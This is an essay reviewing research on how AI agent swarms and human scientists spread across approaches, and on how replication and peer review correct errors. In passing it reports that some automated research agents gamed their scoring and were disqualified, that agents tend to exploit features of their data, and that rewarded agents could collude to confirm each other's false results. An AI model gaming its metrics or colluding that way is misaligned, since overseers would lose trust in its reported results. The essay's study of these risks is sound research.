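*Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 language models with 60 doctoral students and 13 senior researchers on the same task. Each participant, human or model, predicted which features of an academic paper, such as its field or the estimated share of women among its authors, are associated with discussion of racial or gender inequality, and wrote theories to explain the predictions. Li and colleagues checked the predictions against a statistical analysis of a large collection of papers, then showed all participants the results and asked them to revise their theories.

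The human theories were much more spread out than the models' theories. In a text embedding, their average distance from the center of their group was 2.4 times that of the models' theories. A program that looks for dense clusters placed 92 to 100 percent of the models' theories in a cluster, depending on the task, but only 10 to 32 percent of the human ones. After seeing the results, the models changed their theories 42 percent more than people did, yet their new theories were about as close together as the old ones.

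Part of this difference might come from style, since the models' explanations were two to three times as long as the human ones. But Li and colleagues also compared the predictions themselves, which do not depend on wording, and found that the human predictions were 86 percent more diverse on average.

A wider spread of ideas is useful only if some of them are good, and individual models did at least as well as individual people on most of the tasks. Reviewers who did not know who wrote each theory also preferred the models' theories. Human diversity helped when Li and colleagues combined predictions. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, individual people and models both averaged about 0.41 or 0.42 at identifying single features linked to discussion of race. Combined predictions scored 0.584 for people and 0.475 for models. People make different mistakes, which partly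 cancel out when their predictions are combined. The human advantage remained when the two groups were the same size.

On a harder task about pairs of features linked to discussion of race, individual models averaged 0.400 and individual people 0.128. Combining predictions raised the score to 0.528 for the models and 0.348 for the people, but the difference between these combined scores could be due to chance. Diversity can make up for a modest gap in individual ability, but there is no sign here that it makes up for a large one.

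The study covers one subject in social science, and its human participants came from many universities and several disciplines. A single laboratory whose members trained together might produce a narrower range of theories. Even so, the study provides the human comparison that the hivemind experiment lacks, and the models' theories are alike compared with those of the human participants.

### Human scientists who use AI

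*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), later accepted by *Nature*, searched 41.3 million papers published in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025 for those that used AI methods. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year and received 4.84 times as many citations as those who did not. But papers that used AI covered a narrower range of topics.

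Hao and colleagues measured that range by placing papers in an embedding designed for scientific texts and calculating the diameter of the region that a sample of papers covers. They call this diameter the knowledge extent. It was 4.63 percent smaller for papers that used AI than for other papers, and the difference appeared in all six sciences and in more than 70 percent of their subfields. An embedding suits this study better than it suits the hivemind experiment, because this study measures which topics scientists work on.

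Hao and colleagues describe the result as a 4.63 percent reduction in the topics that science covers, but the figure compares samples of papers that used AI with samples of papers that did not. Only 0.75 percent of all papers used AI, so science as a whole cannot have lost that much. The comparison also cannot prove that AI caused the narrowing. The most likely reason is the supply of data. Hao and colleagues found that scientists use AI mainly where data are plentiful, while a topic's popularity and funding had almost no relation to AI use.

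Most of the AI in these papers was older machine learning, such as programs that classify images, and the results for language models are preliminary. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether language models have similar ideas. But it suggests another reason a research swarm might crowd together. Even agents with very different ideas would work on the same problems if only those problems had enough data. Credit may not correct this as it does among Kitcher's chemists, since the scientists who used AI concentrated on the same topics and still received more citations than their colleagues.

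*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026), however, reports that research using AI tends to be more novel and have more impact, though this depends on how scientists use AI. Both findings can be true, because each paper may differ from earlier work while the papers as a group remain similar to one another. In the same way, reviewers could find a model's ideas novel even though most of them were duplicates.

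### Monocultures old and new

In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, Messeri and Crockett (2024) compare this danger to planting a single crop, which is efficient until a disease arrives. They distinguish two forms. In a monoculture of knowing, scientists favor the questions and methods that suit AI tools, and neglect those that depend on local detail or on things that are hard to measure. Similarly, when online studies became popular in psychology, researchers used more questionnaires and observed behavior less, because questionnaires are easy to put online. In a monoculture of knowers, AI systems replace people who differ in training and experience, and the perspective built into the systems is mistaken for a neutral one.

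Scientists who use AI tools may find the narrowing hard to notice. Messeri and Crockett describe an "illusion of exploratory breadth", in which scientists believe they are examining every testable hypothesis when they are examining only those that AI tools can test. A large output strengthens the illusion. Fazelpour and colleagues add that this can happen even when scientists do not consciously defer to an AI system, because the system can influence which methods they come across.

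Messeri and Crockett made their argument before most of the experiments described here, and they took no measurements of their own. Later results support parts of their argument. AI-assisted papers cover a narrower range of topics, which fits a monoculture of knowing, and the tight clustering of AI-generated theories fits a monoculture of knowers. But Claude Code's statistical methods varied, which is evidence against any general claim that AI agents all work in the same way.

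Human science tends toward uniformity too. Bisht and colleagues grant that individual scientists have biases and face the same kind of pressure toward consensus as a model in preference training. Funding adds to the pressure because, as *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) notes, grants tend to reward low-risk proposals that don't challenge accepted views. Messeri and Crockett themselves say that science was long a monoculture of knowers, whose members mistook their shared outlook for objectivity until people from other backgrounds joined them.

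The reply shows that AI should not be held to an ideal standard of diversity that people have never met. But it does not show that AI and human researchers are equally narrow, and in the one direct comparison of theories, the human researchers' were far more varied. Bisht and colleagues answer that AI should be compared with science as a community, where rivals criticize and repeat one another's work. They doubt that consulting more AI systems would correct errors in the same way if the systems tend to agree.

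The range of methods in a field also depends on whether AI systems join human researchers or replace them. The coding agents' analyses were unlike the human ones, and none had a Jaccard similarity above 0.75 with any analysis by the sampled teams. Adding such agents to a field's existing researchers could widen its range of methods, even if the agents were quite similar to one another, but a research swarm that works without people would not get this benefit.

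## What can keep a research swarm spread over different approaches

Suppose an operator gives a problem to twenty copies of one model and lets each copy choose its own approach. If the copies rank the approaches in the same order and each picks the one it ranks highest, they all choose the same approach, like Kitcher's chemists in 1787. A prize would spread them out only if they cared about winning it, and agents have no careers to advance. The operator can instead assign agents to different approaches, make them compete for computing time, or reward them for work that others have neglected.

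### The operator as planner

In the example of the 20 chemists, an operator that knew the return functions would put 13 agents on X-rays and 7 on models, and would need no prize. Operators rarely know that much, but in this example an even split does almost as well. An operator that could not tell which method was better and put 10 agents on each would have a 0.506 chance of success, compared with 0.515 for the best split and 0.432 if all 20 agents used X-rays.

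An even split works well because the operator already has a list of two good methods. If the list instead had ten methods, eight of which cannot work, and the operator assigned two agents to each, the chance of success would drop to 0.145. The operator would do much better letting every agent follow the shared first choice. Spreading agents out helps if a large share of the listed methods are worth trying, or if agents can quickly abandon those that aren't.

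Asaria and colleagues object that a planner cannot know which questions will prove productive. They cite the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that no central planner could gather knowledge dispersed among many people. His argument is weaker for a new swarm, since copies of one model start with the same knowledge, but it becomes stronger as the agents run experiments. An agent that has followed a failed training run in detail may have learned that the idea was sound and one setting was wrong, while the operator sees only a low score.

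### Competition between operators

If several operators work on the same problem, the first to solve it may win publicity and customers, so the incentives of the priority rule probably return among operators. This is an inference from models of human science. Oyama, Sakurai and Kashima (2026), in *MACC*, point out that most studies of research agents assume that one organization controls all the agents.

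Kitcher's lottery can roughly illustrate what might happen with two operators who have ten agents each. Suppose every agent on the successful method has an equal chance of winning the prize for its operator. Once each operator has seven agents on X-rays and three on models, neither can gain by moving any of its agents. The combined split is 14 on X-rays and 6 on models, which gives a 0.512 chance of success. Twenty chemists who compete individually settle at 16 and 4, with a chance of 0.498. The operators divide their agents better because when an operator adds an agent to the crowded method, part of that agent's chance of winning comes from the operator's other agents on the same method.

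This calculation assumes that each operator knows what the other's agents are doing, which rival companies usually keep secret. In Muldoon and Weisberg's simulations, scientists who knew what too few of their colleagues were working on crowded into the easier project. Operators whose models generate similar ideas might also consider the same few approaches. Competition could then produce two swarms that do the same work, with no shared record to show the overlap.

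### Nine agents with directions and nine without

Anthropic's experiment with nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 included a test of assignment. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical account from April 2026, compare two teams of nine. The agents had to train a strong model to judge which of two chat responses was better, using only the judgments of a weaker model. Their score was the share of the performance gap they recovered:

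(s − w) / (c − w)

Here w is the weak teacher's performance, c is the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers, and s is the strong model's performance when trained with the agents' method. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods, and the best recovered 0.23 of the gap between w and c.

Each agent in one team received a different and deliberately vague direction, such as examining a model's internal workings with tools, or giving some training examples more weight than others. The other team received none. The team with directions recovered 97% of the gap in five days, using 800 hours of agent work at a cost of about $18,000. The team without directions improved more slowly and finished lower, though Anthropic reports that it still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the human researchers.

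To see whether the agents stayed spread out, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families of methods, such as data filtering, distillation and self-training. They then calculated the Shannon entropy of the team at each moment:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of agents working in family i. If all nine agents are in one family, the entropy is 0 bits. It is 0.99 bits if they split five and four between two families, and 3.17 bits if each agent has a family to itself.

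The agents given no starting direction soon concentrated on a few families of methods, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. The agents given directions stayed spread out, even though they could read about one another's successes on the forum. A single vague sentence at the start therefore seems to have been enough to keep copies of one model working on different approaches for days.

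But the experiment had only one team of each kind, and the members of a team influenced each other, so it cannot show how much two teams with the same instructions would differ by chance. The directions were also hints from people who knew the field. To separate the value of variety from the value of the hints, Wen and colleagues could have given all nine members of a third team the same hint, or given them directions chosen at random.

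The results suggest that a planner would have struggled to choose the right approach, because several very different methods did well. One estimated when the weak teacher was likely to be wrong and corrected its labels, which recovered 0.78 of the gap. Another kept only the half of the examples whose labels best fitted the strong model's internal representation of the data, and recovered 0.75. A third began with the examples the teacher was most confident about, and recovered 0.68. Wen and colleagues say they had expected many of the agents' successful approaches to fail.

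### Starting points and finished plans

An operator could go further and give each agent a complete idea to carry out. Wen and colleagues tried this with a large pool of ideas that Claude wrote in advance, and the agents did much worse. Too many of the ideas belonged to a few families, and self-training was again the most common. Extra rounds of sampling and debate made the pool more varied but did not solve the problem. Many ideas also sounded sensible but failed, and the agents assigned to them had to keep using computing time on them after the first bad results, when they would otherwise have switched to something else.

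Agents also did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps, from proposal to plan to code. When they could choose their own steps, they often ran a small experiment first to check the assumption behind an idea. These lessons come from development logs, and Wen and colleagues did not test them at full scale. The lessons fit Hayek's argument, because an agent learns things during the work that nobody could have put into its instructions.

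The best method scored 0.97, but it may not work as well elsewhere. On two new kinds of task, it recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. Anthropic also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, and the half-point gain was within the noise. Some agents gamed the scoring, though Anthropic says it detected and disqualified those entries.

Accounts of that last trial differ. Anthropic's summary and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* both say it tested the agents' most effective method. But Wen and colleagues say it tested the method that corrects the teacher's labels, which had recovered 0.78 of the gap, so the best method may never have been tried in production. They also warn that agents tend to exploit features of the models and data they work with. Spreading agents over many methods doesn't protect against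 this if they all try to raise the same score on the same data.

### Five human ideas or one

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner published a follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, with quite different results. Teams of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 trained small models to behave better in ten respects, one at a time. One aim was to reduce sycophancy, or agreeing with a user's stated belief even when it is false. Four other agents first wrote a survey of published methods. The five agents on the team then worked for up to 48 hours, with about half an hour of training for each method, and shared their results on a forum and a leaderboard.

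The agents found methods that worked on all ten problems, including on tests they had never seen, but Anthropic says they mostly converged on methods favored in the research literature. Of the methods proposed for sycophancy, 98 percent trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a technique that builds on published work. For power seeking, 95 percent used preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

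Such broad categories can hide real differences. In the main sycophancy run, 74 percent of the methods, including the winning one, also adjusted the model's internal activity, typically to produce cleaner answers for it to learn from. So the agents varied one technique in ways that mattered, though they hardly tried any others.

Chen and colleagues then tested whether people could provide better directions. They collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with AI safety experience, who could spend up to eight hours on each idea. The agents started from one of these ideas in 30 runs and chose their own direction in another 30. Both groups did about equally well. All the agents had read the same literature, most of it presumably by people, so this result does not show that human ideas are useless. The experiment also does not test variety, because all five agents in a team started from the same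 human idea.

A smaller experiment did test variety. Teams of agents worked on jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to comply with harmful requests. Seven teams received no idea from a human, seven received one idea shared by all five agents, and seven received a different idea for each agent. Chen and colleagues sorted the methods into eight families and measured variety as the entropy of those families over windows of eleven consecutive methods.

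Teams with five human ideas started with an entropy of 1.9 bits, equivalent to about 3.7 equally popular families of methods. Teams that shared one idea started at 1.5 bits, or about 2.8 families. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods. By the second half of the run, all three kinds of team, including those without any human idea, were near 0.4 bits, roughly the entropy when ten of eleven methods belong to the same family. The teams with five ideas did not score higher. Teams without any human idea finished highest, although the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

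### When variety pays

The two studies differ in too many ways for us to explain their conflicting results with confidence. The April directions were vague, whereas the August agents received a complete method and were told to implement it first and keep returning to it. The August agents also began with a shared survey of the literature, which may have led them all to the same well-known techniques. There were fewer agents in August, and they ran a newer model. The August comparison had seven teams of each kind, so the April result is more likely to be partly due to chance.

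The problems may also have differed in how much an agent could lose by choosing the same approach as the others. On jailbreaks and one other August problem, the agents began with one kind of training and switched to preference optimization around the middle of the run, once it did better. Trials were short, so a team that had chosen a poor approach could find out in time to change. If a swarm can easily compare approaches and moves together to the best one, its agents have little reason to work on different ones.

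A swarm can still do much worse if it chooses the wrong family of methods. Chen and colleagues reran the sycophancy problem with restrictions on the training method. Agents that could train only on example answers, which they chose freely, closed 4.5 percent of the gap to a perfect score. They finished last even though they proposed more methods than any other team. Agents that could also train the model to match the outputs of a frozen copy of itself closed 18.7 percent, and agents without restrictions closed 26.4 percent. If a swarm had settled on example answers alone without being restricted to them, more searching within that kind of training would not have helped, though each figure comes from a single run.

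In another experiment, the agents' favorite technique was not always the best available. Chen and colleagues added an AI judge that let agents train a model only if their proposal was surprising enough given the published literature. Agents could resubmit as often as they liked. The restricted team scored higher than the unrestricted team on sycophancy and equally well on power seeking. But when an AI auditor tested the winning methods in long conversations, the surprising method was much safer than the ordinary one on power seeking, while on sycophancy it was worse than the ordinary one and barely better than no training. Forcing agents away from familiar ideas can therefore help them find better methods, but the score may not show which methods are better.

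In the ten main runs, Chen and colleagues also found that teams reached on average about 80 percent of their final score in the first quarter of the run. They conclude that the productive part of a run is its exploratory phase. That is a generous reading, because the first improvements in a search are usually the easiest, and the average spread of methods fell only slightly over the whole run. They also found no correlation between how broadly a team explored and how well it did.

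In two other runs, twelve agents spent a week trying to improve a much larger model on ten measures of safety at once. In one, the best method appeared 80 hours before the end, and 112 later attempts failed to beat it. In the other, the best method appeared 15 hours before the end. An operator that sees such a plateau loses little by moving some agents to a neglected approach, even if variety would not have helped at the start.

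### Competing for computing time

Research City, the society of some ten thousand agents, has no planner who assigns work. A human "mayor" publishes a call for proposals with a topic, budget and time limit, and chooses which labs receive it. Each principal investigator in those labs either writes a proposal or explains in writing why the work is not worth doing. These refusals show the mayor what the agents think of the call.

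The three AI judges score proposals independently. One assesses whether the method can support the claim, another whether the work is worth the resources it would use, and the third whether the risk is worth taking. Each investigator whose proposal wins computing time directs a group of about a hundred agents. Some investigators are mavericks or followers, as in Weisberg and Muldoon's landscape model, and others are skeptics, who propose replications and stress tests. A separate risk setting determines how far an investigator will depart from its lab's usual subject.

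Asaria and colleagues published their first results in October 2026. Labs had submitted about 150 proposals, and a few dozen became projects. The judge of boldness scored proposals about twelve points lower than the other two judges did, on a 100-point scale. Either bold proposals are rare or this judge is too strict, and the researchers suggest rescoring the same proposals with different instructions to find out which.

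The first topic was how to improve the initial training of language models. The call named no technique, but the labs converged on "growth", which means building a large model from a smaller trained one instead of training it from scratch. So a society designed for diversity also concentrated on one idea. The mayor contributed by basing each later call on the labs' papers. A separate call with no set topic did produce work unrelated to growth. The labs may have converged because growth was promising or because they were following each other. Asaria and colleagues plan to measure how varied the funded projects are, which would help distinguish these explanations.

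### A saving that the labs dispute

One of the first labs found that growth gave a small advantage. Its paper left open whether the compute used to train the small model should be added to the large model's total. A lab that had taken no part in the early work then proposed to rebuild the whole training process and include that compute.

This lab reported that the grown model had 17 percent lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, than the same model trained from scratch. It estimated that growing the model reached that quality with about 30 percent less computing. The lab trained three models of each kind, and the gap between the two kinds was almost a hundred times larger than the differences among the models trained from scratch, so a lucky starting point is unlikely to explain it.

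However, a fault in the setup would affect all three models in the same way, and repeating the run would not reveal it. The lab had also rebuilt its training data, so its model trained from scratch performed quite differently from the first lab's. Several labs that never exchanged messages tested whether growth still does better when all the resources it uses are counted, and their answers differed. The mayor has opened another call to settle the question, and the papers have not yet had outside review.

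Asaria and colleagues suggest that a planner could have ordered this test only if it had already suspected the accounting, while their society just had to fund the lab that proposed it. But the first lab's paper had already raised the question, so a planner that read it could have assigned someone to answer it.

The researchers acknowledge that they have not compared Research City's society of agents with a planner or an unorganized swarm given the same computing budget. The comparison is possible, since both could receive the same calls. So far, Research City shows that a large group of agents can operate through calls and grants, but not that this works better than a simpler arrangement.

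### Making agents stay with an idea

The five-idea teams in August started with different approaches but soon converged. To preserve variety, an operator could require agents to stay with an approach for a while. Du and Chung (2026) tested such a rule in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, using Station, a simulated research community with its own archive, mail and meeting rooms. A run lasts 300 rounds, called ticks, and each agent acts once per tick.

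Station has several features that could keep its agents different. Its six agents run models from three companies. Three use Gemini 3.1 Pro, two use Claude Opus 4.8 and one uses GPT-5.5. Each agent spends its first 20 ticks cut off from the others. Agents also receive different research styles, such as analytical or creative. An agent that leaves can pass its notes to a successor and write the successor's instructions.

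Du and Chung added a supervisor agent. The other agents must send it a research proposal and stay with their chosen direction for at least 60 ticks. The supervisor may not suggest directions, and it rejects almost every request to change early. Every 50 ticks, each agent must stop and assess its work from the viewpoint of a human expert. Under one of the eleven prompts for this, the agent must consider whether it is merely following the others and question an assumption they all share. GPT-5.5 writes every assessment, even for agents that run another model, so the assessments may pull the agents toward one model's judgment.

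Du and Chung gave the agents the main questions of three recent papers on AI, without the answers or internet access, and counted how many of each paper's findings they rediscovered. Station found 62.7 percent on average. Codex Multiagent-v2, in which one agent assigns work to others, found 15.4 percent. AI Scientist-v2, which also has a central controller, found between 14.4 and 20.6 percent, depending on the model. All the systems had the same total time for experiments.

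They also repeated one of the tasks, on whether a game-playing program makes plans, without the supervisor and the periodic assessments.

| System | Findings rediscovered on the planning task |
|---|---|
| Station | 75.8% |
| Station without the supervisor and assessments | 57.9% |
| AI Scientist-v2 | 6.1–19.2% |
| Codex Multiagent-v2 | 6.1% |

When Du and Chung removed the supervisor and the assessments together, Station's lead shrank, but most of it remained. The two additions therefore helped, though their separate effects are unknown. The rest of the lead could come from the mixture of models, the early isolation, the archive or something else, since Du and Chung did not remove these one at a time.

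The study measured persistence. Agents stayed with a project for an average of 67.0 ticks with the additions and 55.5 without them. The study did not report how many different directions the agents pursued at once, and six persistent agents could all be working on the same thing. Still, persistence can preserve existing variety, as stubbornness did in Zollman's model, because an agent that must continue for 60 ticks cannot abandon a good approach after one unlucky result.

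The agents' judgment was still weak. One of the planning paper's authors rated 24 of the agents' proposals that went beyond the paper's findings, and gave three quarters of them 1 or 2 points out of 5. Du and Chung also describe a "streetlight effect", in which agents prefer questions that are easy to study. On a task about memory in neural networks, agents often worked on improving performance, which they could measure, instead of explaining how the networks remember and forget. Agents that disagree about methods can still all make this choice.

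### Rewards, grants and assignments

Credit spreads Kitcher's chemists across methods because each chemist who joins a method lowers the reward for the next. A grant system that funds the best proposals has no such effect. If all the judges think X-rays are more promising than models, the X-ray proposals rank highest and take the whole budget. The chemists then all work on one method again, this time because the judges chose it for them.

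To avoid this, judges could score each proposal by how much it adds to the projects already funded, as Strevens's Marge scheme rewards scientists for their marginal contribution. Research City's judges score proposals one by one. Its judge of boldness may help unusual ideas, and if the judges can see an investigator's reputation, the design adds a lottery among proposals near the funding line. But no published rule lowers the score of a fifth proposal on growth because four others are already funded. The mayor can correct this by changing the calls for proposals, but then becomes more of a planner.

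Grant calls can also draw too many proposals when the applicants are agents. One small call in Research City drew almost a hundred, because an agent can write one with very little effort. Human scientists write fewer because each takes weeks. Asaria and colleagues are considering an application fee, a limit on proposals per lab, or a quick check before full review.

Oyama and colleagues propose rewarding agents after they do the work. In their system, MACC, agents with different owners would all work on the same data and post their models, settings and scores in a shared record. If one agent reproduced another's result under the same conditions, both would earn a reward. Unlike the priority rule, these rewards would give agents a reason to describe their work clearly and check each other's work. MACC could also reward intermediate results, and a program could adjust the size of the rewards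 based on what agents did.

Rewarding agents for reproducing results would not by itself spread them out, because it encourages them to return to work already on record. Oyama and colleagues expect the record to spread agents out by showing which areas others have explored. The landscape models showed, though, that researchers can use the same information to avoid their colleagues or to copy the leader. A reward that shrank as more agents joined an approach would push them apart more directly. Oyama and colleagues also warn that an agent and its partner could agree to confirm each other's false results.

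Such rewards seem unnecessarily complicated for an operator that controls every agent. If the operator knows enough to calculate a reward that would send seven agents to model-building, it can assign them there directly. It can also tell agents how many others are working on each approach and ask them to go where they would add most. Agents that are assigned work gain nothing by exaggerating the promise of their own projects, whereas agents competing for grants might.

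The evidence for assignment is mixed, but assignment is easy to try. An operator could give agents vague starting points, require them to stay for a while, and then let them move. The April experiment supports using vague starting points, and Station gives some support to requiring agents to stay. Chen and colleagues could test the combination by repeating their comparison of five ideas with one and adding a period of commitment. This would show whether the variety lasts longer and whether the scores improve.

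When several operators run the agents, nobody can assign them all, so outside rewards or grants become more useful. A funder could offer a prize for a solution by any method other than the leading one. Oyama and colleagues designed MACC for experiments on agents with independent owners, but it is still a proposal without results.

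## How peer review and replication correct errors in human science, and where they fail

Oyama and colleagues propose rewarding AI agents for reproducing one another's results. Human scientists get little credit for replications, although a successful one can make a doubtful finding fairly reliable.

### What one replication adds

Suppose scientists test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. Their studies have a power of 80 percent, which means they detect 80 percent of the true hypotheses. Their false-positive rate is 5 percent, so one in twenty studies of a false hypothesis gives a positive result. They get 80 positive results from the true hypotheses and 45 from the 900 false ones. Of these 125 positive results, 64 percent are correct.

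A second team now repeats all 125 studies, with the same power and false-positive rate. On average, it confirms 64 of the 80 true findings and 2.25 of the 45 false ones. A confirmed finding therefore has a 96.6 percent chance of being true, but one that fails the second time still has a 27 percent chance, because the second team misses 16 true findings.

The calculation is shorter with odds. Each positive result multiplies the odds that a hypothesis is true by

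power / false-positive rate

which here is 0.8/0.05, or 16. The odds start at 1 to 9, rise to 16 to 9 after one positive result, and reach 256 to 9 after two.

Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, start a simulation from the same three figures, but they think in many fields far fewer than 10 percent of new hypotheses are true. Power can also be much lower than 80 percent. Across 44 reviews of research published between 1960 and 2011, mostly in the social and behavioral sciences, they found an average power of 24 percent to detect a small effect. The table keeps the false-positive rate at 5 percent and gives the replication the same power as the original study.

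| Hypotheses that are true | Power | Chance a positive result is true | Chance after one successful replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 64% | 97% |
| 10% | 24% | 35% | 72% |
| 1% | 80% | 14% | 72% |
| 1% | 24% | 5% | 19% |

These figures assume that the two studies' errors are independent. If chance alone produced a false positive, a second study has only a 5 percent chance of producing it again. But a badly calibrated instrument will mislead everyone who uses it. Suppose that 15 of the 45 false positives came from a fault that the second team shares. All 15 will pass the replication, along with 1.5 of the other 30, and only 80 percent of the findings that succeed twice will be true. Further replications with the same instrument would not raise that percentage.

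### Little reward for repeating a study

Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, distinguishes between trusting an experiment because its methods are good enough that it should give the same result again and trusting it because someone has successfully repeated it. Peer reviewers judge only the methods, so a scientist can get credit for a discovery before anyone knows whether it will replicate.

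In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem published nine experiments that seemed to show that people can sense the future. In one, participants did better in a memory test on the words they practiced after the test. Two editors and four reviewers assessed the paper before a leading journal published it. Bem had tested more than 1,000 people and was more careful than many psychologists. Critics pointed to uneven sample sizes and to results that only just reached statistical significance, but Romero notes that one could raise similar suspicions about most papers in the field.

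Researchers in three laboratories then repeated one of Bem's experiments and did not find the effect. The journal that had published Bem's study rejected their paper because it did not accept direct replications, and a second journal rejected it for the same reason. The first journal later published another failed replication, which also combined the results of many earlier attempts.

Standard statistics usually treats a negative result as inconclusive, so a scientist who fails to replicate a finding also has to argue that the effect does not exist. According to surveys that Romero cites, direct replications make up less than 1 percent of published findings in the social sciences, and in psychology the original team carries out most of them. A team that replicates its own work is likely to make the same mistakes again.

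The biotechnology company Amgen did not want to develop drugs from false findings, so its scientists tried to repeat 53 landmark studies in cancer research, sometimes with help from the original researchers. They succeeded with 11 percent. Amgen chose papers that interested it, so this rate may not apply to cancer research in general. Other scientists had cited the papers Amgen could not replicate about as often as the ones it could, which shows that a false finding can earn as much credit as a true one.

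### Publishing too soon

Heesen (2018) argues in *Why the Reward Structure of Science Makes Reproducibility Problems Inevitable* that credit gives scientists a reason to publish results before making sure of them. Replication would be less necessary if they made sure first.

In his model, a scientist decides how likely her result must be to hold up before she submits it. If she aims for a probability p, she can complete λ(p) studies a year. Aiming higher slows her down, each extra step toward certainty costs her more speed than the last, and she can never reach complete certainty. Reviewers accept an accurate paper with probability β and an erroneous one with probability α. If the two kinds of published paper earn credit cₐ and cₑ, her expected credit per year is

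C(p) = λ(p) × [βpcₐ + α(1 − p)cₑ]

The formula for the value of her work to society is the same, except that the social value of each kind of paper replaces the credit. Heesen assumes that accurate papers earn credit that matches their value, while erroneous papers earn more than they are worth, since scientists often go on citing work after others have refuted it. He proves that, under these assumptions, a scientist who maximizes credit never aims for a higher p than is best for society and normally aims for a lower one.

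An example with invented numbers shows how far a scientist's best choice can be from society's. Let p be the probability that her paper is accurate, and let the rate at which she completes papers be λ(p) = 1 − p², which is Heesen's own illustration. Suppose reviewers accept 80 percent of accurate papers and 40 percent of erroneous ones. A published accurate paper is worth 1, both in credit and to society, while a published erroneous paper earns 0.5 in credit and is worth nothing to society. The best p for society is then 0.58, but she earns the most credit at 0.48, where she publishes 4 percent fewer accurate papers and 43 percent more erroneous ones. If each erroneous paper did as much harm as an accurate one did good, the best p for society would rise to 0.70, while her choice would stay the same.

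Even the best choice for society leaves many errors, because a scientist who insisted on near certainty would hardly publish anything. The gap between the two choices would close if reviewers never accepted an erroneous paper, but they would have to predict perfectly which results will hold up. Stricter reviewers would also reject more good papers. The gap would remain even if journals published negative results and scientists announced their analyses in advance. Heesen supports both reforms, but in his model scientists do hasty work even without the practices these reforms are meant to stop. Limiting how many papers each scientist publishes might help, though the right limit would differ between scientists.

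The desire for credit does not explain all careless or dishonest work. In *On Fraud* (2017), the philosopher Liam Kofi Bright argues that scientists who care only about the truth can also have a motive to misreport results. A researcher who is convinced that a treatment works may put a negative result down to bad luck. If she expects an honest report to mislead her colleagues, she may report a success for what she thinks is their own good. Even scientists who don't care about credit would therefore need someone to check their work, preferably someone who doesn't share their convictions.

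### How poor methods spread

Scientific methods can get worse even if no scientist deliberately chases credit. If the scientists who publish most get the jobs and train the next generation, their methods will spread. Smaldino and McElreath simulated this with 100 laboratories that never cheat.

Each laboratory has a power W and puts an amount of effort e, between 1 and 100, into avoiding false positives. Its false-positive rate is

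α = W / (1 + (1 − W)e)

All the laboratories begin with a statistical power of 0.8 and an effort of 75, which gives a false-positive rate of 5 percent. More effort makes studies take longer, so in each round a laboratory starts a new study with probability 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e, where e is its effort. Journals publish every positive result about a new hypothesis and no negative ones. After each round, one of the older laboratories closes, and a laboratory with a lot of credit founds a new one, which inherits the founder's methods with small random changes.

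Under these formulas, a laboratory that cuts corners publishes more often, but more of its findings are false. With an effort of 75, it publishes a new finding about once in 13 rounds, and 36 percent of its findings are false. With an effort of 1, it publishes almost nine times as often, but its false-positive rate is 67 percent and 88 percent of its findings are false. When Smaldino and McElreath held power constant and let effort change over the generations, effort fell and the share of false findings rose.

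The simulation then allowed laboratories to replicate published findings. A replication earned half as much credit as a new finding, and a laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost a hundred times the credit a new finding earned. Replication slowed the decline in the quality of methods but did not stop it.

The evidence from real science is more mixed. In support of the argument, French evolutionary biologists hired by the national research agency in 2013 had published an average of 22 papers when they were hired, compared with 12.5 for those hired in 2005. Psychologists have also urged one another to increase the power of their studies since 1962, and the 44 reviews show no improvement, though no decline either. The reviews are therefore good evidence that urging researchers to improve does not work, but weaker evidence that methods are getting worse. The simulation also leaves out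 anything that might reward careful work directly, such as an employer who reads a candidate's papers.

### Races for priority

In the laboratory simulation, fast work is rewarded because it produces more papers. Speed can also keep a scientist from losing credit to a rival. *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help* (Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan, 2021) simulated scientists who decide how much data to collect before publishing. A larger sample makes a study more reliable but gives competitors more time to publish first. Successful scientists' habits spread to later generations, as in Smaldino and McElreath's model. When being first mattered more, scientists came to use smaller samples, and their results became less reliable.

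Tiokhin and colleagues then tested several reforms. Some journals offer "scoop protection", meaning that for a certain time they will publish a finding even if somebody else has already reported it. This led the simulated scientists to collect more data. But according to ASU News' *How evolution can change science for the better*, some scientists also kept working on questions that already had several answers, so the community studied fewer questions. Some of this repetition may be worthwhile, because a second study of the same question also checks the first.

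In the simulation, larger rewards for negative results made matters worse. Many reformers want journals to publish more of these results, but the simulation rewarded a negative result from a tiny study as much as one from a large study. Tiny studies take little effort and often miss real effects, so scientists could collect many negative results quickly. Rewarding negative results is therefore safer if reviewers first check that a study was large enough to find the effect.

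Making each study take longer to prepare had the opposite effect. Suppose a scientist can test one person a day. If preparation takes 10 days, a study of 100 people takes 3.7 times as long as a study of 20. If preparation takes 100 days, the larger study takes only 1.7 times as long, so keeping the sample small saves her a smaller share of the time. Requiring scientists to register a plan in advance may improve research partly because registration takes time.

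One reviewer complained that the main results seemed inevitable given the assumptions. This criticism is fair because the scientists in the model can gain time only by collecting less data, so evidence from people is useful. *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game* reports an experiment in which competing to be first with an answer led players to gather less information.

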